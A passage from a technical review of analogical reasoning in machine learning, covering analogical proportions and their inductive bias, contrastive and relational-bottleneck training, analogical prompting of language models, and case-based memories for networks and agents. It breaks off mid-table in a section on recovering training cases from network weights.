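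The old argument works for one set of four inputs drawn at random. But a collection of examples usually contains many sets of three that lead to new inputs, and the chance that at least one of them gives a wrong label is larger. The failure in the counterexample is mild, though, because without 1111 all the examples have the label 0, so the rule gets only 1111 wrong.

Cunha and colleagues replaced the bound with one on the average share of wrong votes. If the function differs from an affine one on a fraction δ of inputs, then on average at most 4δ of the votes on an input are wrong. A majority can be wrong only if at least half of its votes are, so the rule mislabels at most 8δ of the inputs. The argument requires that every input receive the same number of votes, and that the two functions be no more likely to differ on the examples used than on other inputs. A learner with a handful of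 examples will rarely meet the first condition.

### From bits to numbers

Many quantities that a learner has to predict, such as a price or a length, are numbers. Cunha and colleagues extended proportions to non-negative numbers by means of the generalised mean. For a chosen power p, a is to b as c is to d if a and d have the same generalised mean as b and c:

((aᵖ + dᵖ)/2)^(1/p) = ((bᵖ + cᵖ)/2)^(1/p)

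For p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and the proportion is a − b = c − d again. As p approaches 0 the mean becomes the geometric mean, and the proportion becomes a/b = c/d. So "2 is to 4 as 8 is to what?" has the answer 10 if p = 1 and 16 if p = 0.

They then proved a counterpart of the affine theorem. Let each input xⱼ have its own power pⱼ, and let the label have the power q. For positive powers, a continuous function is safe exactly when it has the form

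f(x₁, …, xₙ) = (a₁x₁^p₁ + … + aₙxₙ^pₙ + b)^(1/q)

where b and all the coefficients aⱼ are at least 0. With all the powers equal to 1, this is a weighted sum plus a constant.

Suppose a learner must find the longest side of a right-angled triangle from the two shorter sides. It knows the answer in three degenerate cases: 0 for sides 0 and 0, 3 for sides 3 and 0, and 4 for sides 0 and 4. The shorter sides in these cases form a proportion with the new pair, 3 and 4, whatever power defines the proportion. If the learner uses the power 2 for the label, it gets √(3² + 4² − 0²) = 5, which is right. With the power 1, it gets 3 + 4 − 0 = 7. The same examples can therefore give a right or wrong answer, depending on the power used for the label.

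The new theory also covers functions that are only close to a safe one. It measures both the distance from the safe function and the error of the inference as |y^q − z^q|^(1/q), which is the ordinary difference when q = 1. If the distance is at most δ for every input, the error is at most 4^(1/q) δ, or 4δ when q = 1. The factor of 4 arises because each of the three known labels can be off by δ, and so can the true answer. The same formula bounds the average error in terms of the average distance, under conditions like those for bits. The paper is purely theoretical, so it is still unknown how well the method predicts numbers in practice.

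With p = 1, solving a proportion means adding b − a to c. The networks of Minegishi and colleagues seemed to link things to their counterparts by this kind of addition. Dats (2026), in *On the Geometry of Analogical Reasoning in Latent Space*, builds this addition into a network, on the principle that the two members of each example pair should differ by the same displacement in the network's internal representation.

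### Analogy as an inductive bias

For bits, inference by analogy amounts to the affine bias. If at least one affine function fits all the examples, applying the eight-pattern rule repeatedly gives the same answers as a learner that considers only affine functions, and gives no answer where that learner would be undecided. Analogy replaced eleven labels in the parity example because parity belongs to this small family of functions. AND does not, so analogy gave a definite but wrong answer for it.

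The definition of a proportion is part of the bias. Couceiro and Lehtonen compared five definitions for bits, including the two above. With any of the other three, applied to both inputs and labels, the rule is safe only for functions that depend on at most one input bit. The learner has even more freedom with numbers, because any four positive numbers in increasing order are in proportion for exactly one power p. Calling them "in proportion" therefore means little unless p is fixed.

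How the examples are encoded matters just as much, as the problem of telling whether two letters are the same shows. If each letter is a single bit, "same" is 1 ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₂, which is affine, so the rule never fails. With four letters, each letter needs two bits, say A = 00, B = 01, C = 10 and D = 11. Two letters are then the same if their first bits match and their second bits match. That "and" makes the function non-affine, so the rule can fail. For example, from AD, AC and AB, all labelled "different", it wrongly concludes that AA is "different" too.

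Adding one more bit to the description, set to 1 when the letters match, fixes the problem. The label then equals that bit, and the theorem guarantees that the rule will never get it wrong. But the extra bit is the relation the learner was supposed to discover, much as the descriptions given to structure-mapping programs already included SAME(first, third). Analogy can let a learner manage with far fewer examples when the function suits both the definition of a proportion and the description of the inputs, but a handful of examples may not be enough to tell whether it does.

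## Do analogical training and prompting reduce the examples needed?

Structure-mapping programs and proportion rules can learn from a few examples, but only if someone has already included the right relation in the description of those examples. Neural networks can work from raw pictures or text. Researchers have tried to help them learn relations from fewer examples by changing the training data, restricting what the network can compute and, for pretrained language models, changing the prompt.

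To find out how many examples analogical training or prompting saves, a study has to measure how many a network needs to reach the same accuracy with and without it. Most studies instead give the network the same number of examples in both cases and compare accuracy.

### Wrong answers that also follow a rule

Hill and colleagues used multiple-choice picture puzzles. The first row has three pictures in which one attribute, such as the number of shapes, follows one of four relations, such as a steady progression. The second row has two pictures and a gap, which the solver has to fill so that the same relation holds, usually in a different attribute. For example, if the number of shapes rises steadily in the first row, the lines in the second row might have to get steadily darker.

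In ordinary training, the three wrong answers had random values of the right attribute, such as random shades. A network could ignore the first row, because usually only the right answer gave the second row any pattern. When Hill and colleagues hid the first row, a network still chose the right answer 97 per cent of the time after long training. They then picked wrong answers that each completed the second row according to one of the other relations. Without the first row, a network now got only 32 per cent right, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

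The table shows the scores, in percent, of networks trained on each kind of question. All the test questions had wrong answers that followed a relation.

| Test questions | Random wrong answers in training | Contrasting wrong answers in training |
|---|---|---|
| New pairings of familiar attributes | 58 | 83 |
| An attribute missing from training | about 60 | about 80 |
| Values between the trained ones | 45 | 93 |
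| Values beyond the trained ones | 43 | 62 |

The 62 per cent in the last row comes from a network that trained on both kinds of question. Networks that trained only on contrasting answers did somewhat worse on questions with random wrong answers, and training on both kinds largely fixed this.

Hill and colleagues also repeated the first test with four types of network, using a mixture of both kinds of test question. Contrasting answers helped all four, by 5 to 23 percentage points, which supports their view that the data mattered more than an elaborate architecture. But the architecture still made a difference with contrasting answers, where a standard image network scored 82 per cent and a network that compares the pictures in pairs scored 95 per cent. With random answers, the pairwise network scored 72 per cent, no better than the others. Its built-in comparison seems to have helped only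 when the training questions required comparison.

The method depends on knowing the possible relations, because researchers use them to build the contrasting answers. Hill and colleagues tested ways to train without this knowledge, in a version of the task with numbers instead of pictures. Training with answers built from the known relations gave 89 per cent accuracy. Training with the random answers that confused the network most gave 77 per cent, but this fell to 43 per cent when they removed the random answers that happened to follow a real relation. Using a second network that learned to generate confusing answers gave 62 per cent. Ordinary random answers left accuracy at chance, 25 per cent.

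Since every network in the picture experiments trained on 600,000 questions, none of this shows that a small training set would do.

### Puzzles that share a rule

In *Few-shot Visual Reasoning with Meta-analogical Contrastive Learning*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2020) varied the number of examples. They used RAVEN, a set of 70,000 computer-generated puzzles in the style of Raven's matrices. Each puzzle shows eight panels of a three-by-three grid, and the solver picks the ninth from eight candidates.

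For each puzzle X, they made two variants. One, X⁺, has noise in place of one panel but otherwise keeps the rule. The other, X⁻, has the same eight panels in a random order, which destroys the rule. On the surface, X⁻ is the closer match to X, but X⁺ has nearly the same relational structure. Besides learning to answer the puzzles, the network learns to make this sum as large as possible:

log K(X, X⁺) + log(1 − K(X, X⁻))

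Here K is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how similar the network's representations of two puzzles are. The sum is highest, at 0, when K is 1 for the first pair and 0 for the second. Kim and colleagues measured similarity in three ways: by the rules the network inferred, by its internal representations, and by how well it could reconstruct a missing panel from the other puzzle.

They added this objective to CoPINet, the best network for these puzzles at the time. They also tested whether CoPINet would do as well if it simply received the generated variants as extra training data. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would get 12.5 per cent.

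| Training puzzles | CoPINet | With variants as extra data | With all three similarity objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 24 | 28 | 30 |
| 35 | 32 | 35 | 34 |
| 77 | 45 | 46 | 47 |
| 161 | 50 | 51 | 57 |
| 322 | 54 | 58 | 64 |
| 651 | 60 | 69 | 72 |

With the new objective, the network did better when trained on 322 puzzles than plain CoPINet did on 651, and better on 161 than CoPINet did on 322. In this range, the method therefore needs about half as many examples. With the full training set of 42,000 puzzles it added only about 2 points, so the gain grows when data are scarce, but it mostly disappears below 100 puzzles. At 651 puzzles, 9 of the 12 points gained came from the extra data alone.

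People average 84 per cent on RAVEN, well above the best result in the table. Kim and colleagues do not report a test like the one in which Hill and colleagues hid the first row, and the scores alone can't rule out a shortcut in the answer choices.

In a second experiment, the networks trained on puzzles with triangles, squares and hexagons and then had to solve puzzles with pentagons and circles. For this experiment, Kim and colleagues also trained their network to give similar representations to different puzzles with the same rule. It averaged 73 per cent accuracy over the seven puzzle layouts, compared with 57 per cent for CoPINet. The improvement therefore carried over to shapes missing from training, but the rules and layouts stayed the same.

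### Sentences arranged as analogies

Jiang and Merlo (2025), *Analogical Structure, Minimal Contextual Cues and Contrastive Distractors*, uses English verbs such as "roll", whose subject can be either the person who acts or the thing that moves, as in "the player rolled the ball" and "the ball rolled". Each example in the data has two parallel groups of four sentences. The first group starts with a man rolling dice and ends with the dice rolling in a cup. Between these are two hints about who does what, namely that the man "did it" and that the dice was in the cup. The second group follows the same pattern with an explorer and a mat, but its last sentence is missing, and the model has to choose "The mat rolled into a pillow" from seven options. The wrong options break the pattern in various ways, such as having the explorer roll into the pillow.

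Jiang and Merlo trained a small network of about half a million weights on such examples. With 100 of them, it reached an F1 score of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Of the language models they tested without any examples, OpenAI's o3 did best, scoring 0.87. To find out why the small network learned from so few examples, they shuffled the sentences, removed the first group, removed the hints or rearranged the grid. They attribute the result mainly to the analogical arrangement.

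The results support this only in part. All the arrangements reached similar scores once the training set was large enough, and the full arrangement had a slight but fairly consistent advantage between about 500 and 1,500 examples. On a second class of verbs, such as "bake", the original order beat the shuffled one by 0.22 to 0.34. But shuffling disrupts more than the analogy. The network looks for patterns in neighbouring sentences, so a random order would probably hurt it even without a second group to compare. Removing the first group better isolates the effect of the analogy, and doing so made only a small difference.

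Learning from 100 examples also depended on a lot of earlier training and human work. The small network was given sentences encoded by BERT, a pretrained language model with about 110 million weights, and linguists chose the verbs and designed the templates and wrong answers. The language models used for comparison had at most five examples in the prompt and no training on the task. Jiang and Merlo describe this as a comparison between ways of learning, not a general judgment of language models.

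Training on analogies can carry over to new subjects. The most encouraging case in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, a survey by Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), is T5-large, a pretrained language model. After fine-tuning on analogies drawn from databases of general knowledge, its accuracy at completing analogies from other subjects rose by 44 to 63 percentage points, reaching up to 80 per cent.

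Other attempts transferred less. Models fine-tuned largely on word-form analogies, such as "member is to members as fact is to facts", got worse at analogies about meaning. In another study, training helped a model recognise that a relates to b as c relates to d, but not that a relates to c as b relates to d. In *Self-supervised Analogical Learning using Language Models* (2025), a form of analogical training improved a language model's accuracy on abstract versions of general questions by 11.7 per cent on one test, 11 per cent on another and 1.2 per cent on a third. These gains don't measure how many examples the training saved.

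### Letting only relations through

Another approach changes the network so that it can't use the surface of its inputs. Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, review several such networks. Taylor Webb, the first author, also led the studies of letter-string analogies in GPT-3 and GPT-4. A relational bottleneck is any mechanism that passes on only the relations between the inputs to the part of the network that does the reasoning. For inputs x₁ to x_N, that part receives

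R = {r(xᵢ, xⱼ)} for all pairs i ≠ j

where r compares two inputs, usually by multiplying their lists of numbers together and adding up the products.

The idea comes from information theory. Suppose a network compresses its input X into a summary Z and uses Z to predict the answer Y. A good summary makes

I(X; Z) − β I(Z; Y)

as small as possible. I(A; B) is the mutual information, the number of bits that knowing A reveals about B, and β sets how much a correct prediction is worth compared with a short summary.

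Suppose the input is three shapes, chosen from 100 and arranged in the pattern ABA or ABB, and the task is to name the pattern. There are 2 × 100 × 99 = 19,800 possible inputs, so if all are equally likely, a summary that records the shapes contains log₂ 19,800, or about 14.3 bits. A summary that records only which shapes match contains 1 bit, which is all the answer requires. The first summary scores 14.3 − β and the second scores 1 − β, so the second has the lower, better score whatever β is. It is also better than an empty summary, which scores 0, if β is greater than 1.

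Like the affine bias, the bottleneck reduces the number of examples needed by ruling out most rules in advance. Three shapes can match or differ in only five ways (AAA, AAB, ABA, ABB and ABC), which leaves 2⁵ = 32 possible yes-or-no rules. Five well-chosen examples are enough to identify the right one. If the examples are random, about 65 are enough, by a learning-theory bound, to be right on 90 per cent of inputs with 95 per cent confidence. Without the bottleneck, there are 100³ = 1,000,000 possible inputs and 2^1,000,000 rules. The calculation assumes that the network can already tell whether two shapes match, which a real network has to learn.

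One network of this kind is the Emergent Symbol Binding Network. Given pictures of a dog, a cat and a dog, it stores an encoding of each picture with a note from a separate part of the network, the controller. When the third picture arrives, the network compares its encoding with the stored ones, finds that the first matches best and returns the first note to the controller. The controller never receives the encodings, so pictures of a plane, a car and a plane lead to the same result.

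In one test, researchers trained seven networks, including a transformer, on 5 of 100 shapes and tested them on the other 95. Only the network whose controller does not receive the pictures directly handled the new shapes well, though most of the others had done well when no shapes were withheld. According to Webb and colleagues, this network can learn such patterns from as few as 4 examples, while young children typically need fewer than 20 and standard networks need thousands. Similar networks whose controllers received the pictures directly needed about ten times as much data and did not generalise as well.

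These are by far the largest reductions in the examples needed from any change to a network or its training, but they come from tasks designed so that only the relations matter. The counts include only distinct examples, not how many times the network trained on each one. The simplest versions can compare things only for similarity, and in only one respect. A later version, the Abstractor, can represent relations in which order matters, such as "greater than", and it learned to sort objects from fewer examples than a transformer did. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that human reasoning mixes relations with concrete content, and suggest bottlenecks that let some of the content through. The single trainable number that helped transformers compare symbols is a milder version of the same idea, because it makes comparison easier without blocking anything else.

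### Asking the model for its own examples

Language models have already trained on many problems and solutions. Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners*, tried to exploit this by asking a model to recall similar problems and write out their solutions before solving the given one. They call this analogical prompting. In one example, an airline hands out three steak and three fish meals at random to a crew of six, and the model must find the probability that both pilots get fish. GPT-3.5 first wrote and solved three problems about drawing coloured balls from a bag, then gave the right answer, 3/6 × 2/5 = 1/5.

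On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, GPT-3.5 got 77.8 per cent right with this prompt, compared with 75.8 per cent when told only to think step by step and 76.7 per cent when given five solved examples from the dataset. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, the scores were 37.3, 33.9 and 34.9 per cent, in the same order. The average gain across all the tasks and models was about 4 points.

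The method reduces the examples a user has to supply from about five to none. It does not reduce the data a model needs in training, and it depends on that data. An older and weaker OpenAI model scored 9 per cent on GSM8K with examples it generated itself and 10 per cent with supplied ones. A stronger model from the same family scored 61 per cent with its own examples and 54 per cent with supplied ones.

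Yasunaga and colleagues reviewed 50 problems that a model had solved and 50 that it had not. The examples the model wrote were relevant and correct for 35 of the solved problems and 28 of the unsolved ones. Example quality was therefore only loosely connected to success, and the model solved 15 problems after writing examples that were irrelevant or wrong.

### Does the resemblance matter?

If analogical prompting works by analogy, examples that resemble the problem should help more than examples that do not. Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Relevant or Random* by instructing GPT-3.5 to write either relevant examples, as before, or random ones of various kinds. With biology examples, for instance, it might explain how photosynthesis works before solving an algebra problem. The last column covers five tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. Scores are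 percentages.

| Examples the model wrote | GSM8K | MATH | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 71.5 | 33.3 | 63.2 |
| Random, same type of problem | 75.1 | 36.3 | 60.4 |
| Random, other types | 76.3 | 34.1 | 56.4 |
| Biology | 75.3 | 34.6 | 61.7 |

Relevant examples were best on BIG-Bench Hard and worst on both sets of maths problems. Qin and colleagues suspected that relevant maths problems are harder, so the model makes more mistakes solving them. When they checked 50 of each kind by hand, 62 per cent of the solutions to relevant problems were right, compared with 86 per cent for random maths problems.

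Qin and colleagues then took the examples out of GPT-3.5's answers, placed them in the prompt and corrected their solutions with GPT-4. On GSM8K, relevant and random examples then gave about the same accuracy, roughly 75 per cent. On MATH, accuracy rose from 37.0 to 44.4 per cent with relevant examples, but only from 39.2 to 40.0 per cent with random maths examples. Qin and colleagues conclude that correctness matters and relevance doesn't. Their MATH result suggests that relevance may matter once the examples are correct, but they tested only 500 problems, so a difference of about 4 points could be due to chance.

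The correctness of the examples doesn't explain everything either. When Qin and colleagues replaced the final answers in the example solutions with random numbers, accuracy on MATH fell by only 1 to 2 points. Most of what the model could do did not depend on the examples. They did not test GPT-3.5 without any examples, so the experiment cannot show how much the random examples helped.

The benefit may come from writing the example. *Not the Example, but the Process* (Gwak, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared models that wrote an example and then solved the problem in the same response with models that received the same example ready-made. GPT-4.1 got 48.8 per cent of GSM8K right with no example, 57.9 per cent when it wrote one and 49.1 per cent when it received one. Four other models also did best when they wrote their own. On MATH, ready-made examples gave some models a larger share of the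 gain than on GSM8K. GPT-4.1, for instance, scored 33.3 per cent with no example, 39.4 per cent when it wrote one and 37.4 per cent when it received one.

But the starting scores are suspiciously low. In tests by Yasunaga and colleagues, GPT-3.5, a much weaker model, got 75 per cent of GSM8K right without examples. The prompts that Gwak and colleagues used may have led the models to answer with little or no written reasoning. If so, writing an example may have helped mainly by getting them to reason in steps. Yasunaga and colleagues also found that examples written in a separate step worked about as well.

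Worked examples help recent models with maths less than they helped older ones. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that part of their apparent benefit on GSM8K came from the grading. A common grading program took the last number in a response as the answer, and it often marked models wrong because they had put the answer in a box earlier. Examples helped by teaching the models the expected format. Once the researchers fixed the grading, examples no longer improved the results of recent open models such as Qwen2.5, whichever of several methods the researchers used to choose the examples. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" made little difference to the largest Qwen2.5 model. Older and very small models, such as Llama 2 7B, still benefited from examples.

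*ReasonLab* (Preet, Lin and Patel, 2026), the broadest test of analogical prompting, used ten sets of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics, medicine and maths. Across eight model configurations without a separate reasoning stage, analogical prompting raised average accuracy by 4.7 points, from 48.3 to 53.0 per cent. Telling the models to think step by step raised it by 4.4 points, and the difference between the two methods was not significant. In *Enhancing Reasoning with Collaboration and Memory* (2025), analogical prompting did better than step-by-step prompting on two reasoning tasks and worse on a third.

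Preet and colleagues also tested two GPT-OSS models from OpenAI and two Qwen3 models, all open models that reason at length before answering. No prompting method, including analogical prompting, changed their average accuracy by more than about half a point. Turning on reasoning raised accuracy by 12.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers tested the strongest closed models with only the direct prompt.

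## What does case-based reasoning add to a neural network?

Analogical prompting has a language model make up its own examples, whereas case-based reasoning starts from problems that someone has already solved and keeps them in a memory outside the network. Storing a case takes one step, while training a network on it takes many small changes to weights, which also affect everything else the network does. That makes a case memory attractive for few-shot learning. The memory could help the network find the pattern that several cases share, or it could simply supply a relevant fact when the network needs it.

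### The four steps

Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, describe the method as a cycle of four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. One of their examples is a financial consultant who remembers an earlier client with similar troubles. To illustrate the steps with invented figures, suppose a bakery with a monthly profit of €10,000 could not keep up with its loan, and cutting the repayments to €3,000 a month solved the problem. Now a café with a monthly profit of €6,000 has fallen behind on its loan.

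1. **Retrieve.** The consultant looks for the most similar past case and finds the bakery.
2. **Reuse.** Copying the old solution would mean repayments of €3,000, half of the café's profit. The consultant adapts it instead. The bakery paid 30 per cent of its profit, so the café should pay €1,800.
3. **Revise.** The café tries the plan and misses its payments in winter, when it has few customers. The consultant changes the plan to €2,400 a month in summer and €1,200 in winter.
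4. **Retain.** The consultant stores the café's case, including the reason why equal payments failed.

The second step uses analogy. The consultant solves "10,000 is to 3,000 as 6,000 is to what?", which applies the bakery's ratio of repayment to profit to the café, rather than reusing the old repayment. The answer depends on which relation is kept. Keeping the bakery's €7,000 difference between profit and repayment would have the café paying minus €1,000. The bakery's case alone does not show which relation matters. The consultant knows that from general experience with loans, and Aamodt and Plaza note that general knowledge usually plays a part throughout the cycle.

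They contrast this with exemplar-based methods, which give a new item the class of the most similar stored one. The answer comes from a fixed list of classes, so there is nothing to adapt. The simplest of these methods use no general knowledge, so they need relatively many examples to compensate.

Retrieval is also difficult because the retrieved case must be similar in relevant ways. A physician should remember an earlier patient because of the symptoms, not the hair colour. Some early programs matched descriptions by their surface features, while others, such as PROTOS, could match features that were worded differently but had similar meanings. This required extensive general knowledge, and the user had to explain any feature that PROTOS lacked information about.

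Some of these programs also generalised. CYRUS, which Janet Kolodner built at Yale to answer questions about the travels and meetings of the US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance, grouped similar cases under a list of the features they shared. That list is a kind of schema, much like the ones SAGE builds, but it mainly helped the program find the cases again. Aamodt and Plaza remark that it is usually easier to keep a concrete experience than to generalise from it.

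### Comparing with an average

Most neural networks that use stored examples skip adaptation altogether. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, represent a class by the average of its examples. A network h turns each input into an embedding, and the average of the embeddings of the k examples of class c is the prototype of that class:

p_c = (1/k) Σᵢ h(xᵢ)

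A new input x goes to the class with the nearest prototype. With squared distances, the probability of class c is

p(c | x) = exp(−‖h(x) − p_c‖²) / Σ_c′ exp(−‖h(x) − p_c′‖²)

Suppose the task is to tell two species of bird apart from three photographs of each, and each photograph's embedding has only two numbers. The first species has embeddings (1, 1), (3, 1) and (2, 4), which average to the prototype (2, 2). The second has (6, 5), (8, 6) and (7, 4), which average to (7, 5). A new photograph at (4, 4) has a squared distance of 8 from the first prototype and 10 from the second, so the network assigns it to the first species with a probability of 0.88.

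The network's weights don't change when it is shown the two species. *Meta-Learning for Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Classification* (2018) explains that all the learning happens beforehand, through metalearning on small practice problems.

The syllable rules show what this method lacks. Suppose one class is the sixteen ABA sentences, the other is the sixteen ABB sentences, and the embedding records only which syllable is in each position. "Wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe" contain none of the familiar syllables, so each has a squared distance of exactly 3.75 from both prototypes, and the network can only guess. Adding one number to the embedding, 1 if the first and third syllables match and 0 otherwise, separates the classes. The squared distance from "wo fe wo" to the ABA prototype is still 3.75, but the squared distance to the ABB prototype is now 4.75, so the network classifies the sentence correctly.

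Like SAGE, averaging keeps what the examples share and reduces the influence of their particular syllables. But it treats each input as a single point and never matches parts of one example with parts of another, so it can use a relation only if the embedding already encodes it.

### Matching part by part

*Analogy-Forming Transformers for Few-Shot 3D Parsing* (Gkanatsios, Singh and colleagues, 2023) presents Analogical Networks, a neural network that pairs up parts. It divides a 3D object, given as a cloud of points, into pieces such as the legs, seat and back of a chair. It has a memory of objects that people have already divided.

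For a new object, the model retrieves the stored object with the most similar embedding. It turns each part of the stored object into a query by averaging the features of that part's points. Six layers of attention pass information between these queries and the points of the new object, and the model then assigns each point to the query that fits it best. If the query for a stored chair leg collects a group of points, those points form the corresponding part of the new object and can take the chair leg's label. Extra queries, which belong to no stored object, collect the points that the stored parts do not account for.

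Gkanatsios and colleagues trained the system on twelve kinds of object, including chairs, lamps and clocks, and tested it on tables, beds, dishwashers and refrigerators. They compared it with DETR3D, a similar transformer with no memory, and with Re-DETR3D, which attends to the retrieved parts but does not use them as queries. The scores measure how well the division into parts agrees with the human one, with 100 being perfect agreement.

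| | 1 example, fixed weights | 1 example, fine-tuned | 5 examples, fixed weights | 5 examples, fine-tuned | Familiar kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 30.4 | 39.4 | 30.4 | 52.7 | 74.3 |
| Re-DETR3D | 38.2 | 46.5 | 46.8 | 55.6 | 74.3 |
| Analogical Networks | 49.0 | 50.6 | 52.0 | 57.0 | 72.5 |

With one example and no change to its weights, Analogical Networks did better than DETR3D fine-tuned on that example. The comparison with Re-DETR3D is more informative because both systems have a memory, but only Analogical Networks matches parts explicitly. Explicit matching added 11 points with one example and fixed weights, but only 1.4 points with five examples and fine-tuning. It did not help on familiar kinds of object.

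The network needed separate training to learn to match parts. Gkanatsios and colleagues first trained it on pairs made from a single object, with one copy rotated and deformed, so they knew which parts corresponded. Without this training, the system's score for naming the parts of new kinds of object from five examples fell from 26.0 to 4.7 out of 100.

Part-by-part matching, used by Analogical Networks, did not beat the simple averaging of prototypical networks at naming parts from one example. Analogical Networks scored 20.4, against 27.5 for a version of prototypical networks that was also given the kind of object as input. With the same information, Analogical Networks scored 26.2. It did much better than the prototype version only on familiar kinds of object with many examples, scoring 50.6 to 30.0.

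The experiments also don't show how much the system relies on relations between parts. It has the position of each stored part, and its queries can exchange information, so it could use the way the parts fit together. But it may match a table leg to a chair leg simply because both are thin and near the floor.

### Memories for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps, often using tools such as web search. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, give such an agent the whole cycle of Aamodt and Plaza. Its case bank stores what the agent did in each situation and whether it worked, failures included. In situation s, with case bank M, the probability of taking action a is

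π(a | s, M) = Σ_c μ(c | s, M) · p_LLM(a | s, c)

Here μ is the probability of retrieving case c, and p_LLM is the probability that the language model chooses a when c is in its prompt. The model's weights stay fixed, and only μ improves with experience.

The agent estimates how useful a case is by averaging the outcomes of its past uses, giving more weight to tasks similar to the current one. Suppose case A succeeded on a task with a similarity of 0.8 to the current one and failed on a task with a similarity of 0.2. Its estimate is (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. Case B has one success and one failure on equally similar tasks, so its estimate is 0.5. The probability of retrieving a case is proportional to e^(estimate/α), where α controls how much the agent experiments. With α = 0.1, the agent retrieves A rather than B about 95 per cent of the time.

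Training also adjusts the similarity measure so that the estimates predict results better. Two tasks can then count as similar because the same cases help with both, even if they are worded differently. This is a sensible answer to the physician's problem with hair colour.

Zhou and colleagues report that the case memory added 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points on out-of-distribution tasks. On the test set of GAIA, a collection of long tasks that need tools, the full system scored 79.4 per cent. The system mainly used GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which are now old, and stronger models might gain less from stored cases. In the formula, reuse and revision both take place inside p_LLM, so the case bank only determines what goes into the prompt, and the language model has to draw the analogy by working out how the old case applies.

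*Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores lessons drawn from past cases, whereas Memento stores records of the cases themselves. After each task, the system goes through the log and sorts the lessons into background knowledge, warnings based on failures, and reusable procedures. For instance, if a task failed because some data had the wrong format, the system may store the advice to recheck field formats. A fourth part of the memory orders past cases from easy to hard.

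This comes closer to extracting a schema, because a procedure that has worked repeatedly is a pattern that several cases share. A warning, though, can come from a single failure, without any comparison. Ma and colleagues tested the method on six kinds of complex task, such as diagnosing problems in the training of a language model. It matched or beat all four alternatives on every kind, and its advantage was larger on the harder tasks. Lessons learned by one agent could also be used by others.

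The result provides little evidence on whether lessons are better than raw cases, because none of the alternatives was a memory of the agent's own past cases. The alternatives were no help, a few worked examples, a checklist and a set of general rules. The test was also small, with a single case for each kind of task, presented in five wordings and three rounds.

### When the memory returns the wrong case

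All these systems depend on finding a suitable case, and they often miss the best one. Gkanatsios and colleagues measured how much this lowers the score of Analogical Networks. With the weights fixed, they gave the system five examples of the right kind of object and varied how it chose among them. It scored 48.5 when it chose at random, 53.8 with its own retrieval, and 61.9 when it always used the example that turned out to work best. Perfect retrieval would therefore add about 8 points, while fine-tuning added 4.5.

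In this system, retrieving the object whose points lie closest to those of the new one works little better than choosing an object at random. Singh (2022) also tried this method in *Analogical Networks*, an earlier account of the same project. It scored 52.7, against 52.2 for a random choice and 54.2 for the learned embedding, in a version of the system whose scores differ somewhat from the published ones. Differences this small are close to the variation between runs.

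Language models have trouble judging relevance too. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues, 2025) uses invented credit card applications with up to ten factors, such as a limited credit history or a stable job. Under its rules, an old case is relevant only if the new applicant has every factor in it. Each decision starts from a default outcome, which a relevant case with the opposite outcome can overturn. A more specific relevant case can then overturn that one.

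Suppose the bank once refused an applicant with a limited credit history, and approved another with a limited credit history and a low income but a stable job. A new applicant has a limited credit history and a good relationship with the bank. The second case is irrelevant, because nothing suggests that the new applicant has a low income or a stable job. The first case applies, so the answer is to refuse.

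In the researchers' system, a language model reads each old case, decides whether it is relevant and lists its factors. A fixed program then applies the rules. The researchers compared this system with giving a language model all the cases in one prompt, with or without instructions on how to argue. The table shows the percentage of right answers for GPT-4o, averaged over the two possible defaults.

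| Factors in the new case | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument-based system | 35 | 45 | 70 | 84 | 97 |
| One prompt | 57 | 66 | 54 | 48 | 49 |
| One prompt with instructions | 59 | 65 | 50 | 26 | 36 |

Fungwacharakorn and colleagues conclude that explicit rules matter more as the number of factors grows, but their system's task also gets easier with more factors. If the new case has all ten, every old case is relevant and there is nothing to filter out. If it has six, only about one old case in sixteen is relevant, and the language model tended to accept irrelevant ones. With six factors and ten old cases, there is a better than even chance that none is relevant, which makes the default the right answer. Always giving the default would therefore have been right more than half of the time, while the system was right 35 per cent of the time. Its reasoning rules worked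 well once it had the right cases, and its failures came from poor retrieval.

With the single prompt, the model sometimes just counted the factors for and against the applicant, even when instructed to ignore which side each factor favored.

### Does a trained network already contain its cases?

A separate memory would add less if a network's weights already preserved the cases it had trained on. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?* that weights can preserve cases in a form that researchers can recover. Their method splits a decision into contributions from individual training cases.

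They take the network's internal representation φ(x) of each case and fit a linear formula to it that predicts how well each possible action would turn out. Let rᵢ(a) be the result of action a in training case i. The fitted score for a new case x is then a weighted sum of past results,

Q̂(x, a) = Σᵢ αᵢ(x) rᵢ(a), with αᵢ(x) = φ(xᵢ)ᵀ G⁻¹ φ(x)

where G is the sum of φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ over all the training cases. The weight αᵢ(x) is the same for every action. To compare two actions, one multiplies each weight by the difference between their results in that case.

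In a small example with three past loan applications, each application is represented by a single number, φ. The new application has φ = 3, and G = 1² + 2² + (−1)² = 6.

| Past case | φ | Gain from approving over refusing | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +3 | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

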